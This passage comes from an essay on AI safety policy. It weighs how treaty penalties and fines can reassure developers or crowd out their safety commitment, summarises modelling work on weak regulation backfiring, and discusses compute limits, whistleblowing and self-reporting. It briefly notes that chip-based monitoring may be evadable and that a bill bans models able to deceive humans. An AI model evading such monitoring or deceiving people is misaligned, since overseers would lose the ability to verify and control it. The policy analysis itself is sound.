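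A penalty could help people who already want to behave well. Suppose a developer values careful testing at 10 if its rival is also careful, and at 0 if the rival cuts corners and takes its customers. Cutting corners is worth 8 against a careful rival and 4 against a careless one. The developer prefers to be careful only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will be careful too. At even odds, it expects 5 from testing and 6 from cutting corners, so it cuts corners. A penalty of more than 1 for cutting corners would then make testing the better choice.

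Now a treaty binds both companies, and the developer becomes 90 percent sure that its rival will test. Testing is worth 9 and cutting corners 7.6, so the developer tests. Suppose the treaty also crowds out some of the staff's commitment and makes testing worth 1 less in every case. The developer now needs to be 83 percent sure of its rival, so at 90 percent it still tests. If the loss were 2, it would go back to cutting corners unless the treaty's fine made testing the better choice. A treaty can therefore reassure a company and crowd out commitment within it, and the developer's choice depends on the relative size of the two effects.

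Penalties also seem to help treaties work. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties had been more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and included enforcement mechanisms. This comparison measures the total effect of enforcement, including any loss of commitment. Governments may choose to enforce the treaties they already mean to keep, but the finding is still evidence against the idea that enforcement usually does more harm than good.

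Treaty enforcement can reassure companies only if it binds the rivals they worry about. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. A company that raises this objection could be a conditional cooperator, willing to pause if its rivals do, or it could be making an excuse not to stop. A treaty would help distinguish the two, because a company could no longer use that excuse once its rivals were bound.

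A more radical reply is that a ban doesn't need anyone's goodwill. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and MIRI's draft would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's own figures, a cluster that size would need about two years to reach the banned amount of training. If inspectors can find the larger clusters, it makes little difference whether engineers believe in the ban, resent it or see it as a business matter. The damage in the earlier numerical model came from neglect of safety work that inspectors couldn't see, and a company barred from training a leading model has much less of that work to neglect.

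Commitment therefore matters more under the milder treaty. Scholefield and colleagues would let companies keep building powerful models under supervision, so safety would depend every day on whether engineers followed up strange results. Auditors would assess safety culture directly, which could encourage managers to take it seriously but could also turn it into another thing to document. A company can train its staff, hold meetings and appoint a safety committee to satisfy auditors, while its engineers still find that nobody wants to hear about problems.

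Even a ban depends partly on commitment. Each year, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third, according to Scher and colleagues, so their draft treaty also bans some kinds of research. A few researchers with ordinary computers could break that rule unnoticed. To catch them, the draft relies on interviews, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues expect some whistleblowers to come forward because they fear the technology. In their commentary, they add that most researchers want to obey the law, and that making dangerous research socially unacceptable would probably have a large effect.

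Baker and colleagues conclude that whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, whereas monitoring built into chips or attached to them will probably be possible to evade until engineers have made much more progress. An early AI treaty would thus depend most on people willing to tell the truth about their own employers or governments. Scher and colleagues consider paying whistleblowers, but worry that governments would see this as paying citizens to betray their countries. Crowding-out research suggests that payment could also deter a scientist who would have spoken out of conscience, because she may not want others to think she did it for the money.

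### A backfire without a change of motive

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that regulation can make AI products less safe, but for reasons unrelated to commitment. It models two entirely self-interested parties, a company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for instance for medical advice. They share the revenue, and each invests in safety because a safer product earns more.

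Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product brings in 20, which the companies split equally, and each company pays the square of the number of units it adds. The developer and the specialist each add 5 units, so the product has 10 units and each company makes a profit of 75.

A regulator now requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 8 units of safety. The developer can choose to add nothing, because the specialist will have to supply all 8. The developer then makes 80 instead of 75. The specialist makes only 16 but stays in business, and the product's safety falls from 10 units to 8. Without the rule, the developer would have made only 50 by adding nothing, because the specialist would have added its usual 5 units.

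If the regulator instead requires 6 units from the developer and 12 in the finished product, each company adds 6 and makes 84. Both are better off than with no rule, because each can rely on the other to do its part. Laufer and colleagues call this a commitment device. This is the assurance argument again, though the companies in this model have no moral motives.

"Weak" here describes the standard. The model assumes penalties strict enough that companies always obey, so it can't show what happens when a company treats a fine as a price. It also assumes that customers pay more for safety, which is doubtful when the dangers fall mostly on other people. The model is a useful warning to anyone looking for crowding out in company records, because a developer that cut its safety budget after a law took effect might have lost its commitment, or it might have noticed that the law made someone else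 responsible.

### Designing penalties that do less harm

Severe penalties are safest where the rule is clear and inspectors can check it. The best example is a fixed limit on the size of training runs. If the penalty weakens anyone's commitment to staying below the limit, inspectors can still enforce it, and no company could mistake losing its chips for a fee. Larger penalties did not reliably work better in the experiments, so severity alone does not guarantee compliance. But a heavy penalty for one visible act affects less of the work inspectors can't see than small fines for many acts would.

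The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act attaches its heaviest penalties to a vague standard. According to Reason's opinion article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill bans any system with one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it punishes reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. One trait is the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models have. Another, according to Roll Call, is the ability to deceive humans. If a safety team tested a model for deception and found some, its results would be evidence for a prosecution that could lead to 20 years in prison. A team that did not test would have less evidence to hand over, although a court might call that reckless. If the sponsors want such tests, the bill should protect the people who run them.

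Danish-style protected reporting has the best evidence behind it, though all that evidence comes from other industries. MIRI's draft would provide part of this by protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, cancelling secrecy agreements that silence them, offering them asylum and setting up secure channels for researchers who accidentally make a banned discovery. Most of these measures protect an employee who reports an employer. An AI treaty would also need to protect a company that reports itself, perhaps by letting investigators examine an incident but barring them from using the report as evidence. Companies that had hidden or ignored the danger would have to lose that protection, because otherwise they could break the rules and avoid penalties by confessing.

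It might also help to separate information collection from punishment. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification devices that double as enforcement tools, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any use of them. They are worried about abuse of power, but separating the roles should also make engineers less afraid to answer an inspector's questions. The separation can't be complete, because an inspector who finds a secret data centre has to report it.

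Developers would probably accept standards more readily if they had helped to write them. In Tyran and Feld's experiment, a mild fine worked when the group had voted for it, and Asnières spent a year designing its fine with parents. But those parents and players would bear the harm if the rule failed, whereas an AI company can write itself an easy rule and leave much of the danger to others. SB 53 lets each company draft its own framework, which gives it a sense of ownership but also a reason to be vague. It would be better for engineers from several companies to develop the tests with the safety institutes, and for governments to set the limits and penalties. The evidence for this is indirect, because taking part in a technical committee differs from voting.

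Giving reasons takes little effort. MIRI's draft requires any government that uses force or sabotage to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. A fine could come with a similar statement, so that the company's staff learned what danger the breach had created as well as how much it cost. But judging by the German survey on climate rules, a good explanation probably won't overcome people's dislike of a rule.

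Governments should also avoid introducing a penalty they are likely to withdraw, since withdrawing it could leave them trusting each other less than before. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. That may be the only way to get a treaty, but companies that had disclosed voluntarily for years might cut back when disclosure became compulsory, as the most generous people did in the Senegalese experiment.

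A treaty can at least state in advance what would end its restrictions. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including a record of researchers solving AI control problems over many years. If a restriction ended because its conditions had been met, companies and governments would have less reason to think the others had stopped caring about safety.
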